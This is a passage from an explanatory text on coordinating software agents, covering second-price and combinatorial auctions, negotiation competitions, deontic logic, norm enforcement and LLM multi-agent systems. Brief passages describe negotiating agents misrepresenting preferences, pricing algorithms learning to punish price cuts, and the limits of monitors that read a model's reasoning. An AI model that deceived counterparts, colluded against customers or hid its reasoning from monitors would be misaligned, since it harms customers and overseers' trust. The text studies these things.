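When the winner pays the highest rival bid, the buyer cannot do better than bid its true value of 100. If the highest rival bid is 90, any bid above that wins at a price of 90, so bidding 92 saves nothing, and bidding less than 90 loses a profitable purchase. If the highest rival bid is 110, the buyer can win only by paying 110 for something worth 100 to it. The buyer therefore doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. If winners paid their own bids, it would have to guess, and it might bid 85 in the hope of a bargain and lose to a buyer who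 values the item less.

The same idea addresses dishonest bids in the contract net. A manager can give a task to the lowest bidder and pay it the second-lowest bid. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a telephone that collects bids from phone companies before each long-distance call. If three companies would accept 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, the 18-cent company wins and receives 20 cents. The caller pays two cents a minute more than the lowest bid, but the companies no longer gain from spending money to predict each other's bids.

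Separate auctions work badly when the value of one item depends on getting another. Suppose a courier firm, A, needs two consecutive slots at a hospital's loading dock. It values the pair at 100 and a single slot at nothing. Firm B values the first slot at 40, and firm C values the second at 45. If the hospital sells the slots separately, A could pay for the first and then lose the second. A combinatorial auction lets firms bid on bundles, so A can bid 100 for the pair without bidding on either slot alone. The hospital then chooses the compatible bids with the highest total value, so A wins with 100 against a combined 85 from B and C.

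This flexibility takes a lot of computation. The number of bundles grows exponentially with the number of items (Payne, 2013, *Bargaining / Negotiation*), and 20 slots give over a million. Finding the best combination of bids is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

When the second-price rule is extended to bundles, each winner pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. Firm A would pay 85, and honest bidding remains the best strategy. But revenue can fall to zero. Suppose A offers 100 for the pair, and B and C each value their slot at 100. B and C win, and neither pays anything. Without B, the best total for the others would have been 100, and C already gets 100 with B there. The same is true for C, so the hospital earns nothing despite A's offer.

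A related rule, the Clarke tax, encourages agents to report their preferences honestly when they choose a joint plan as a group. The taxes have to leave the group, because returning them could give agents a reason to lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard this money as wasted, but see the loss as the price of stability.

### Offers with reasons attached

In all these methods, the agents' preferences stay the same throughout the negotiation. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons as well as offers, and a good reason can change an agent's preferences. If the seller shows that the item uses less electricity than the buyer assumed, the buyer might raise its valuation from 100 to 110, which would move Nash's price to 85. If the buyer explains that it needs the item for only a week, the seller could offer to rent it out instead.

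Katia Sycara studied how negotiating agents can change each other's goals, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast this with their assumption that goals are fixed. Changing goals makes new deals possible, but a designer also has to specify when an agent should believe an argument, since a seller, for example, has a reason to exaggerate. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that most current research concerns plain exchanges of offers.

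### What wins in competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has tested negotiation strategies every year since 2010. In its usual format, two agents negotiate over several issues at once, such as price and delivery date. Each agent knows its own utility function and its payoff if the talks fail, but not the other agent's. The agents take turns until a deadline, and each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. Organisers have scored agents on their own utility, and sometimes on the two agents' total utility or on fairness.

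*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the 2025 competition, which attracted 42 teams. In the main league, one agent dealt with several others in sequence, and the value of each deal depended on the rest. For example, a buyer might want exactly ten units in total from several sellers. Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and weighted them by probability, stopping at a set depth to limit computation. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide how fast to concede. Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance, but they list SAC Agent, a joint winner, among the agents that ignored them.

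In the supply-chain league, agents run factories and negotiate with several suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb for that market rather than complex models of their opponents. The winner of the harder track based its minimum price on its expected production and storage costs, so that every contract should make a profit.

An even simpler strategy, MiCRO, raises doubts about what the competition measures. It ranks all deals from its best to its worst and starts by proposing the best. It moves one step down the list only when its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has, and otherwise repeats an old offer. In the sale, with whole-number prices, a MiCRO seller would start at 100 and a MiCRO buyer at 60, and they would meet at 80. MiCRO learns nothing about its opponent, yet it came second of 15 in 2023. It came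 only ninth of 19 in 2022, but a later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among the entrants, so agents would have little reason to switch away from it.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among three agents and found that it outperformed the ANAC winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO's inventors do not recommend it for practical use, and concluded that the standard test problems may be too simple for sophisticated strategies to have an advantage. That seems to explain MiCRO's success better than the idea that modelling an opponent is useless.

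ANAC's main league rewarded deception in 2026. Each agent's score combined its gain from the deal with a share of an extra point, which depended on how accurately each agent had estimated the other's preferences. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart, who likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that she also wants bananas most, she can seem generous by giving them up while keeping the cherries and apples. Her trick works because alternating offers with private utilities, unlike a second-price auction, do not remove the incentive to misrepresent preferences. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a separate league, which held its first full edition in 2026, where agents bargain with people and add free text to their offers.

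### Where the numbers come from

ANAC gives each agent a utility function, but a real owner has to supply one. If a purchase involves a price, a delivery date, a warranty and a colour, with five options for each, there are 625 possible deals to score. A common shortcut is to score each option separately and weight each issue, which takes 20 scores and four weights. But then the value of fast delivery, for example, cannot depend on the price, even if the owner would pay extra only for an urgent order.

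An agent given the wrong utilities will bargain skilfully towards the wrong goal. If a buyer tells their agent that an item is worth 100 to them when it is worth only 75, the agent may agree to pay 80 and leave the buyer with a loss of 5.

Some methods need less information. MiCRO needs only a ranking of the deals, and a bidder in a second-price auction needs a single number. Firms can also often calculate their utilities from costs and profits, as the factories do in the supply-chain league. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that act for individuals on matters of taste.

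### A limit on every protocol

Even agents that know their own utilities exactly face a limit that better rules cannot remove. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a sale between one buyer and one seller whose valuations are private and independent, and who cannot be sure in advance that a deal would benefit both. They proved that no protocol can have all of these properties:

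- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
- Neither agent gains by lying about its valuation.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported value of 60, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value of 100. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both can be honest, but someone else has to pay the difference of 40.

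A protocol without a subsidy must miss some deals that would benefit both agents. Suppose the buyer names a bid and the seller an ask, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which our buyer bids 75, our seller asks for 65, and they trade at 70. A seller who values the item at 80 would ask for just over 78 and fail to trade with the same buyer, even though any price between 80 and 100 would benefit both. In this equilibrium, agents trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary protocol without a subsidy can do better in this case.

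The limit comes from private information, so it applies to LLM agents as much as to classical ones. The second-price auction does not contradict it, because honesty is best for the buyers but the seller can still gain by overstating the lowest price it would accept. The limit does not apply to the delivery agents because each can do the other's work and both know how much work that takes. The lost gains from trade shrink quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows, since one agent's lie then has little effect on the price. A firm that owns both agents can avoid the problem by programming them to report their valuations truthfully.

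## Norms written in logic and enforced by the system

Agreements, protocols, auctions and social laws work only if agents follow them. An agreement over a hospital's only charger, for example, is of little use if a robot can ignore it and take the charger anyway. Classical researchers therefore also want explicit norms, written as statements that agents can reason about and that a separate program can check against events.

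Most software contains no such statements. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) offers the simple explanation that a program already models ideal behaviour and so should never break a rule, but responds, following the computer scientist Frank Dignum, that autonomous agents can break rules. An agent may have a desire stronger than its obligation, or two norms may conflict so that it has to drop one. It cannot weigh a norm against anything else if the norm exists only as an option missing from its code. Explicit norms also let the hospital lower the speed limit for every robot without changing any supplier's software.

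### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave deontic logic its modern form in 1951. It adds three operators to ordinary logic, and any one of them can be used to define the other two. In the table, ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| O *p* | *p* is obligatory | Basic |
| P *p* | *p* is permitted | ¬O¬*p*: the opposite of *p* is not obligatory |
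| F *p* | *p* is forbidden | O¬*p*: the opposite of *p* is obligatory |

If *b* stands for "the robot blocks the corridor", the hospital's ban is F *b*, or equally O¬*b*. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, has two main axioms:

- **No conflicts:** O *p* → ¬O¬*p*. What is obligatory is not also forbidden.
- **Distribution:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*). If it ought to be that *p* leads to *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.

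Logicians usually explain these formulas through possible worlds. For any situation, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in that situation is true. Then *p* is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, permitted if it is true in at least one, and prohibited if it is true in none. The no-conflicts axiom means that there is always at least one acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O *p* does not imply *p*, and a robot can break a norm without contradicting the logic.

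The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists many things that the system cannot express. An important one for software is a rulebook that doesn't mention an action, because the system requires every action to be obligatory, forbidden or optional. A hospital might want its robots to ask a person in such cases, but it would need a richer logic to write that rule.

### Chisholm's paradox

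In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem. In his example, a man named Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones does not go.

The story is consistent, and none of its four statements follows from the others. But the most natural translation into standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction. Let *g* mean that Jones goes and *t* mean that he tells his neighbours.

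| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O *g* | Jones ought to go |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them |
| 4 | ¬*g* | He does not go |
| 5 | O *g* → O *t* | Line 2 and distribution |
| 6 | O *t* | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬*t* | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬*t* | Line 6 and no conflicts |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could derive an obligation to do anything.

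Giving the two conditional norms in lines 2 and 3 the same form doesn't help, because one of them then becomes redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it already follows from O *g*, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and a conditional about his not going is trivially true there. For the same reason, it would also be obligatory that he *does* tell them if he stays at home. If line 2 becomes *g* → O *t* instead, it follows from the fact that Jones does not go.

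Another quick fix is to drop the no-conflicts axiom, on the grounds that real obligations sometimes conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few people accept this. Jones would still be obligated both to tell and not to tell, though nothing in the story suggests such a conflict. And in any system of this family, a single conflict makes every action both obligatory and forbidden.

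The norm about what Jones should do if he stays at home is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when someone violates another obligation. Enforcement consists largely of such obligations. For example, borrowers ought to return library books on time, and if they don't, they must pay a fine. A logic that can't handle violations is therefore of little use for enforcement.

Logicians disagree about which step in the derivation to reject. Some accept the move from "he does not go" to "he ought not to tell", and say that the norm about telling if he goes describes only an ideal situation. This creates a problem in an example from James Forrester (1984), in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If the mere fact that he will kill her triggers this norm, he has an obligation to kill her gently while he could still leave her alone. Others therefore let a fact trigger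 a fallback obligation only when it is too late to change the fact. This is sensible for robots too, since a robot that merely expects to miss a delivery should still hurry, and should turn to the procedure for missed deliveries only when it can no longer arrive in time.

### Norms as inputs and outputs

*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) starts from the observation that norms are neither true nor false. People can obey or break a rule against blocking the corridor, but the rule itself cannot be true. The paper therefore writes each norm as a pair (*a*, *x*) rather than as a formula. The pair means that *x* is obligatory in situation *a*. A set of such pairs takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

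Jones has three norms: (always, go), (go, tell) and (not go, not tell). If the input is that he does not go, and the machine may feed its outputs back in, it produces "go" and then, from "go", "tell". It also produces "do not tell" directly from the original input, which gives Chisholm's contradiction again.

Makinson and van der Torre repair this by setting aside just enough norms to make the output consistent with the input. The machine finds the largest sets of norms whose output doesn't conflict with the facts, and derives obligations from those. In *Constrained I/O logics*, Parent and van der Torre (2015) work through Jones's case with the following results.

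| Fact | Norms the machine keeps | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Jones does not go | (go, tell), (not go, not tell) | Do not tell |
| Jones goes | All three | Go and tell |

When Jones stays at home, the machine has to set aside (always, go), because "go" conflicts with his staying there. It can keep (go, tell), which has no effect without "go" as an input. The obligation to go then disappears from the output, so a system that is meant to penalise Jones has to record his violation separately.

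The method also handles several levels of violation. Parent and van der Torre give the example of someone who ought to keep a promise, ought to apologise if they break it, and ought to be ashamed if they break it and don't apologise. A hospital could write an escalating penalty the same way, with a fine for blocking the corridor and a suspension for not paying the fine.

Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge weaknesses in their repair. In one of their examples, a cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway needs a fence and a warning sign. The owner gets a dog. If "neither a fence nor a dog" is a single norm, the machine sets it aside, and the owner has to put up a fence and a sign. Most people would think that splitting this norm into "no fence" and "no dog" leaves its meaning the same, but it changes the result. Only "no dog" then conflicts directly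 with the fact, so "no fence" remains and conflicts with the norm that requires a fence, and the machine returns two conflicting answers.

Splitting a norm into separate norms can also help. Suppose the only rule is "neither a fence nor a dog". If it is a single norm, getting a dog also removes the ban on fences. Splitting it in two would keep that ban. Makinson and van der Torre considered splitting every norm in advance but thought it looked like hacking.

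Logicians are still proposing repairs. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also requires the obligations it derives to be consistent with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents norms as constraints that other considerations can override. It uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states conditions and a solver finds what satisfies them. Engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree, but they should test a rulebook on cases in which someone has already broken a rule.

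### How an agent decides whether to comply

Once an agent has derived its obligations, it still has to decide what to do. The simplest design treats norms as hard constraints, so the agent discards any plan that would break one. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agents that write software. An agent building a login system, for example, would reject a plan that puts secret access keys in the code and choose one that complies. This makes the agent predictable, but leaves it with no way to proceed if every available plan breaks some norm.

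A designer can instead assign each violation a penalty in the agent's utility function. The agent then subtracts the expected penalty from the expected gain. A robot might block the corridor to avoid hitting a patient and accept the penalty. But it will also block the corridor for an ordinary parcel if the parcel is valuable enough, so this approach works only if the designer sets each penalty correctly.

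The BOID architecture of Broersen and colleagues treats obligations as one motive among several. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each of these components contains if-then rules. The agent starts from its observations and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies a rule from whichever component ranks next, returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and continues until no rule applies. A rule cannot apply if its conclusion contradicts something the agent has already accepted, so the higher-ranking components limit what the lower ones can add.

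Suppose a robot is in the corridor and running late. It has an obligation not to stop there and a desire to stop there when late, because unloading on the spot is quicker. The robot acts on whichever is ranked higher.

| Ranking after beliefs | Type of agent | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Social and open-minded | Keeps moving |
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Social and single-minded | Stops only if it had already decided to |
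| Desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish and open-minded | Stops |

Broersen and colleagues consider only the six rankings that put beliefs first. They set aside the other eighteen because an agent that lets its desires override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. They note that even a social agent may break a norm if it had already decided to do something else and does not reconsider.

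A simple ranking cannot handle every conflict. Broersen and colleagues borrow the example of Al, who has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris but can do only one. If Al is going to break his promise to Bob, he must also warn him. Bob's task may be trivial, but Al would look unreliable if he gave no warning, and this could affect which promise he should break. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of consequences before selecting one.

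In a design based on costs, a large enough fine can change what an agent does. In BOID, a fine makes no difference to an agent whose desires outrank its obligations, unless the agent also desires to avoid fines. The operator of a system that admits agents from many suppliers cannot know which design each agent uses, so the system needs some enforcement of its own.

### Prevention and its limits

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining an action as obligatory if failing to do it necessarily makes someone liable to a sanction. Prevention works differently, because an agent that cannot perform a forbidden action never becomes liable to a sanction for it.

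Electronic institutions rely heavily on prevention. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and others in Barcelona developed them in the 1990s, modelling them on a Spanish fish market. The designer specifies the roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and a set of scenes, such as registration, auction and payment. Each scene has its own protocol, and further rules determine how agents move between scenes. In later versions, every outside agent communicates through a "governor", a program that belongs to the institution and forwards only the messages that the current scene permits. If an agent tries to bid before it has registered, the governor does not forward the bid to the auctioneer.

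The fish market also used sanctions. If a buyer bid more than it could pay, the auctioneer fined it and restarted the round. If the buyer couldn't pay the fine, the auctioneer expelled it.

MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier presented in 2002, describes an organisation in three parts. The structural part lists roles and groups, and how many agents may fill each role. The functional part breaks shared goals into smaller ones and bundles these into missions. The deontic part links the other two by stating which missions each role permits or obliges an agent to take on. A hospital might allow one supervisor and ten couriers, divide "deliver the noon medicines" into collecting, carrying and confirming, and oblige couriers to take on the carrying.

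The software that manages such an organisation can prevent a forbidden action if the action has to pass through something the software controls, such as a message channel or a lock. It can reject the registration of a second supervisor, for example. Prevention works much less well for obligations to act, because an agent can always do nothing. The software cannot make a courier carry a parcel, so it has to detect the omission and respond to it.

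The system can also respond by repairing the harm instead of imposing a penalty. In an example from Dam and colleagues, an agent carries out a plan that obeys all the norms, but a misconfigured component records users' internet addresses in a log. The proposed monitor would detect this and remove the addresses immediately, which would help the users, whereas fining the agent would not.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that agents explain themselves before anyone decides on a sanction. They draw on research into public accountability, which distinguishes an information phase, a debate and a judgement. An agent first gives an account of what it did, then answers questions and defends itself, and may point to circumstances outside its control. The outcome might be a penalty, compensation, a correction of the error or a new procedure. They offer this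 as a research agenda and have not yet tested a complete system.

### How large a penalty has to be

As with the fine for blocking the corridor, a penalty deters an agent that maximises its expected utility only if

detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation.

The economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation the basis of a theory of crime in 1968. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a norm and the monitor catches 20 per cent of violations. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50. With a penalty of 40, the agent expects to lose 8 and still gains 2 overall, while with a penalty of 60 it expects to lose 12 and does better to comply.

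The required penalty changes considerably with the details of the case.

| Case, with a gain of 10 | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches 20 per cent of violations | 50 |
| It catches only 5 per cent | 200 |
| It catches 20 per cent, and the system also takes back the gain | 40 |
| It catches 20 per cent, but also wrongly fines 5 per cent of agents that comply | About 67 |

False alarms raise the fine needed to deter cheating, because agents that comply are sometimes fined too. The required fine is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that is 10 / (0.20 − 0.05), or about 67. An agent that always complies would then pay more than 3 on average each time, a third of what it could gain by cheating, and some honest agents might prefer to leave.

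Large penalties also have to be collectable. If each agent has left a deposit of 30 and has nothing else to lose, raising the fine above 30 has no further effect. To deter violations, the monitor would have to catch more than a third of them. Agents that can abandon their deposit and return under a new name are even harder to deter.

The formula assumes that the penalty affects something the agent's decisions depend on. Designers of classical agents can ensure this by including fines in the utility function. Designers of LLM agents can only find out how the agents respond to sanctions by running experiments.

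### Who does the punishing

A central monitor can apply the same standard to everyone, but it has to observe a great deal, and the norms go unenforced if it fails. The agents themselves are often better placed to notice violations. But punishing violations usually burdens the punisher, while everyone benefits from the improved behaviour, so each agent would rather leave it to others.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Each of his 20 players had several chances to defect. A player that defected gained 3 points, and each of the other players lost 1. Any player that saw the defection could punish it, in which case the defector lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players differed in boldness, the risk of being seen that they would accept, and in vengefulness, the probability that they would punish a defection they saw. High scorers left more copies of their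 strategies in the next generation, with occasional random changes.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. Only one run ended with a partly established norm against defection, and two ended with a great deal of boldness and almost no vengefulness. According to Axelrod, punishment first makes boldness lower a player's score, so defections become rare. Punishing the few that remain still lowers the punisher's score, so vengefulness declines as well. Once few players are willing to punish, boldness raises a player's score again.

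He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. A player that saw a defection and did not punish it could itself be punished, and again the target lost 9 and the punisher lost 2. With the metanorm, the norm against defection became established in all five runs. A player that sees a defection saves 2 by not punishing it, so it does better to punish if it would otherwise have more than a 2/9 chance (about 22 per cent) of losing 9. This is the deterrence condition again, with the 2 saved as the gain from the violation.

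Metanorms also need enforcing, which could require an endless series of further norms. Axelrod avoided this by having one trait, vengefulness, govern both kinds of punishment, so no player could punish defectors while ignoring bystanders who failed to punish them. A later replication gave players a separate probability for each kind, and the norm still emerged and took fewer resources to enforce. However, when researchers ran the model well beyond 100 generations, established norms collapsed, which is a reason to have a central authority.

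Peer punishment also does not ensure that a norm is good. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a result by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. It also describes an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep their prices above the competitive level. The algorithms punished any price cut with a temporary price war, which kept prices high and left customers worse off.

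### What a designer can prove

The strongest argument for this approach is that designers can check a system before they switch it on. For example, two robots might share a doorway that fits only one. Each robot is away, waiting or inside, which makes nine combinations, and a waiting robot may enter only if the other is not inside. A program called a model checker starts with both robots away and follows every permitted step. It reaches every combination except the one with both robots inside, so the robots cannot collide in the doorway.

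The same search can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Under this rule, one robot could go through the doorway repeatedly while the other waits forever. The designer can prevent this by adding a rule that robots enter in order of arrival. Designers can also check whether agents can always leave a scene of an electronic institution, or whether two norms in a rulebook ever require incompatible actions.

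These proofs apply to the real system only if it matches the model. If the model doesn't allow for breakdowns, the proof doesn't cover a robot that stalls in the doorway. Proofs about sanctions are also weaker than proofs about prevention. A designer may be able to prove that every detected violation leads to a fine, but concluding that agents will comply requires assumptions about what they want.

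Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) object in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* that people must translate each norm by hand from ordinary language into logic, and that this has restricted the method to simplified environments. Dam and colleagues suggest extracting an initial set of norms from a project's policies and having developers help refine it. That would save some work, but a person would still have to notice when a formula has lost part of a policy's meaning.

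Monitors can enforce only what they can observe. A corridor camera may show that a robot has stopped but not why. The hospital could replace "do not unload in the corridor" with "do not stop for more than 20 seconds", which the camera can check. But the camera would then report a robot that waits half a minute for a patient's bed to pass, and miss one that unloads in several short stops.

Norms that contain words such as "reasonable" are the hardest to formalise. A hospital might want robots to give way to staff "within a reasonable time", which could mean ten seconds for a nurse who is not in a hurry and no delay for a resuscitation team. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the general problem in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but a dictionary definition of "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates.

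Classical researchers can reply with "counts-as" rules, which define when a fact falls under a term in a norm. For example, a wait might count as unreasonable if it lasts more than ten seconds, or if an alarm is sounding. These rules keep the judgement in one place, where the hospital can inspect and revise it, but someone has to think of each exception before a robot meets it. Courts handle unforeseen cases by asking a judge what was reasonable, and the debate that Cranefield and Oren propose would give agents a similar procedure. The agent hearing the explanation would still need some way to tell whether an excuse is reasonable.

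## Coordination through dialogue, prompts and training

Deciding whether a robot's excuse is reasonable takes common sense about patients, corridors and delays. Language models have learned much of this from text, and many developers conclude that agents built on them need few hand-built protocols. Two such agents can work out what a situation requires and tell each other in a sentence. On this view, designers should state goals and principles in plain language and train models to act on them, instead of listing every permitted message and forbidden act.

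### Roles and a shared conversation

The first widely known systems of this kind appeared in 2023. In CAMEL, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology used prompts to give two copies of a model different roles. One might play a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other a programmer who writes it. On its turn, each copy wrote the next message based on its role prompt and the conversation so far. The researchers had to add rules to the prompts, including a ban on swapping roles, because the programmer sometimes started giving the instructions. Some pairs also got stuck in a loop of thanking each other.

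Microsoft's AutoGen extended the idea to groups. A manager program passes each message to every participant and picks the next speaker, and it can ask a language model to make that choice. A participant can also be a person, or a program that runs code.

MetaGPT imitates a software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, engineers and a tester. Its agents write documents, such as requirements lists and designs, and post them to a shared pool, where each role reads only what it needs. The developers wanted to stop errors from spreading through idle chat between models. Group size is another reason for this kind of structure. *Beyond Self-Talk* notes that groups of equals need more communication and coordinate less well as they grow. Ten agents, for example, form 45 pairs, and in an open conversation each agent has to read every message.

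### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

Many developers now put one model, the orchestrator, in charge of the others. In an "agent swarm", as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, the orchestrator creates sub-agents while the work is under way and chooses their roles, tools and underlying models to suit the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator that answers research questions:

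1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan in memory, because the system discards text once the conversation exceeds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. It creates sub-agents and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and a boundary where its task ends.
3. The sub-agents search in parallel and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more sub-agents.
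5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

Unlike a manager in the contract net, the lead agent needs no bids, because it can create a sub-agent for each task. The wording of the brief it gives each sub-agent matters a great deal. When early versions asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Other early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple questions.

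Anthropic describes its prompts as "good heuristics rather than rigid rules", but some include recommended numbers: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from doing more work rather than from how the work is divided. The design avoids some of the hardest coordination problems because the sub-agents don't talk to each other and the lead agent waits for a whole batch to finish before continuing.

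The orchestrator has more to do when the parts of a job have to fit together. In an example from Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a director agent for a marketing campaign commissions market research, designs, advertising copy and a media plan from four specialists. It checks the designs against the research and resolves contradictions before combining everything. The director can become a bottleneck because one model may be unable to keep track of all four sets of results.

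### Shared files and forums

Agents can also coordinate through a shared workspace. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. An agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, as gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026) explains. The others saw the file and chose different tasks, and the agent deleted it when the work was done. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for about $20,000.

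The files in that folder are locks, like the one a classical robot requests at a doorway. A lock can't combine two agents' changes to the same code, but Carlini could rely more on the models for that. The agent that found the conflict read both versions and worked out how to merge them.

Agents that share a forum can even divide the work themselves. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum and received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and began to specialise without being assigned specialities. The best group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told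 to search. Excluding those, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the forum helped mainly by letting agents choose where to look.

### Debate between agents

In a debate, agents criticise each other's answers before settling on one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version in 2018 in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They hoped a judge who could not solve a problem could still tell which side had the better argument, because each side would point out the other's false steps. In a 2023 version by Yilun Du and colleagues, several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds.

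A simple vote shows why this might help. If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 per cent of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Debate can do better than voting if one agent with a sound argument persuades the other two, but it can do worse if the persuasive agent is wrong.

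The Chinese company Moonshot AI claims in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* that independent sub-agents avoid groupthink by design. Anthropic's experiments give reason to doubt this when the agents are copies of one model. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their version of the code the same name. A debate between agents is more useful if they have different information or run on different models.

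### How norms reach the model

The quickest way to give an LLM agent a norm is to write it in the system prompt. The program around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, manages this prompt. An operator can read the norm and change it in a minute, but whether the model follows it depends on training.

In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

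1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so a lead of one point means a preference of about 73 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A norm can enter this way without anyone writing it down. If people consistently prefer answers that keep private details private, the model learns to keep them private.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many of these human judgements with written principles. In the first of two stages, the model drafts an answer to a difficult request, criticises the draft against a principle, and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices would.

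OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) teaches a model the policy itself. Developers show the model the written policy with each request and have it reason about which parts apply before it answers. A second model grades the results. Developers then remove the policy from the requests and train on the best examples, so that the model learns to recall the relevant rules on its own. Further training rewards answers that comply with the policy. OpenAI still describes its reasoning models as able to follow specific guidelines because they think before they answer.

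After training with Constitutional AI, a model may give a compliant answer without considering any principle. With deliberative alignment, the model often cites the rule it is applying when it reasons in writing. A monitor can read this reasoning, though it may not show everything that influenced the answer.

### A purchasing agent and a customer's address

Suppose a furniture shop's purchasing agent has the instruction "Share personal information only when the task requires it". A delivery firm's agent is preparing a quote for moving a table and asks for the customer's name and home address. The purchasing agent checks its reply before sending it.

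| Step | What the purchasing agent writes |
|---|---|
| **Draft** | The customer's name and full address |
| **Critique** | A quote depends on distance and access. The customer has not ordered yet, so the firm doesn't need to know who they are or exactly where they live. |
| **Revision** | The postal district, the floor and whether there is a lift, with an offer to send the address once the customer orders |

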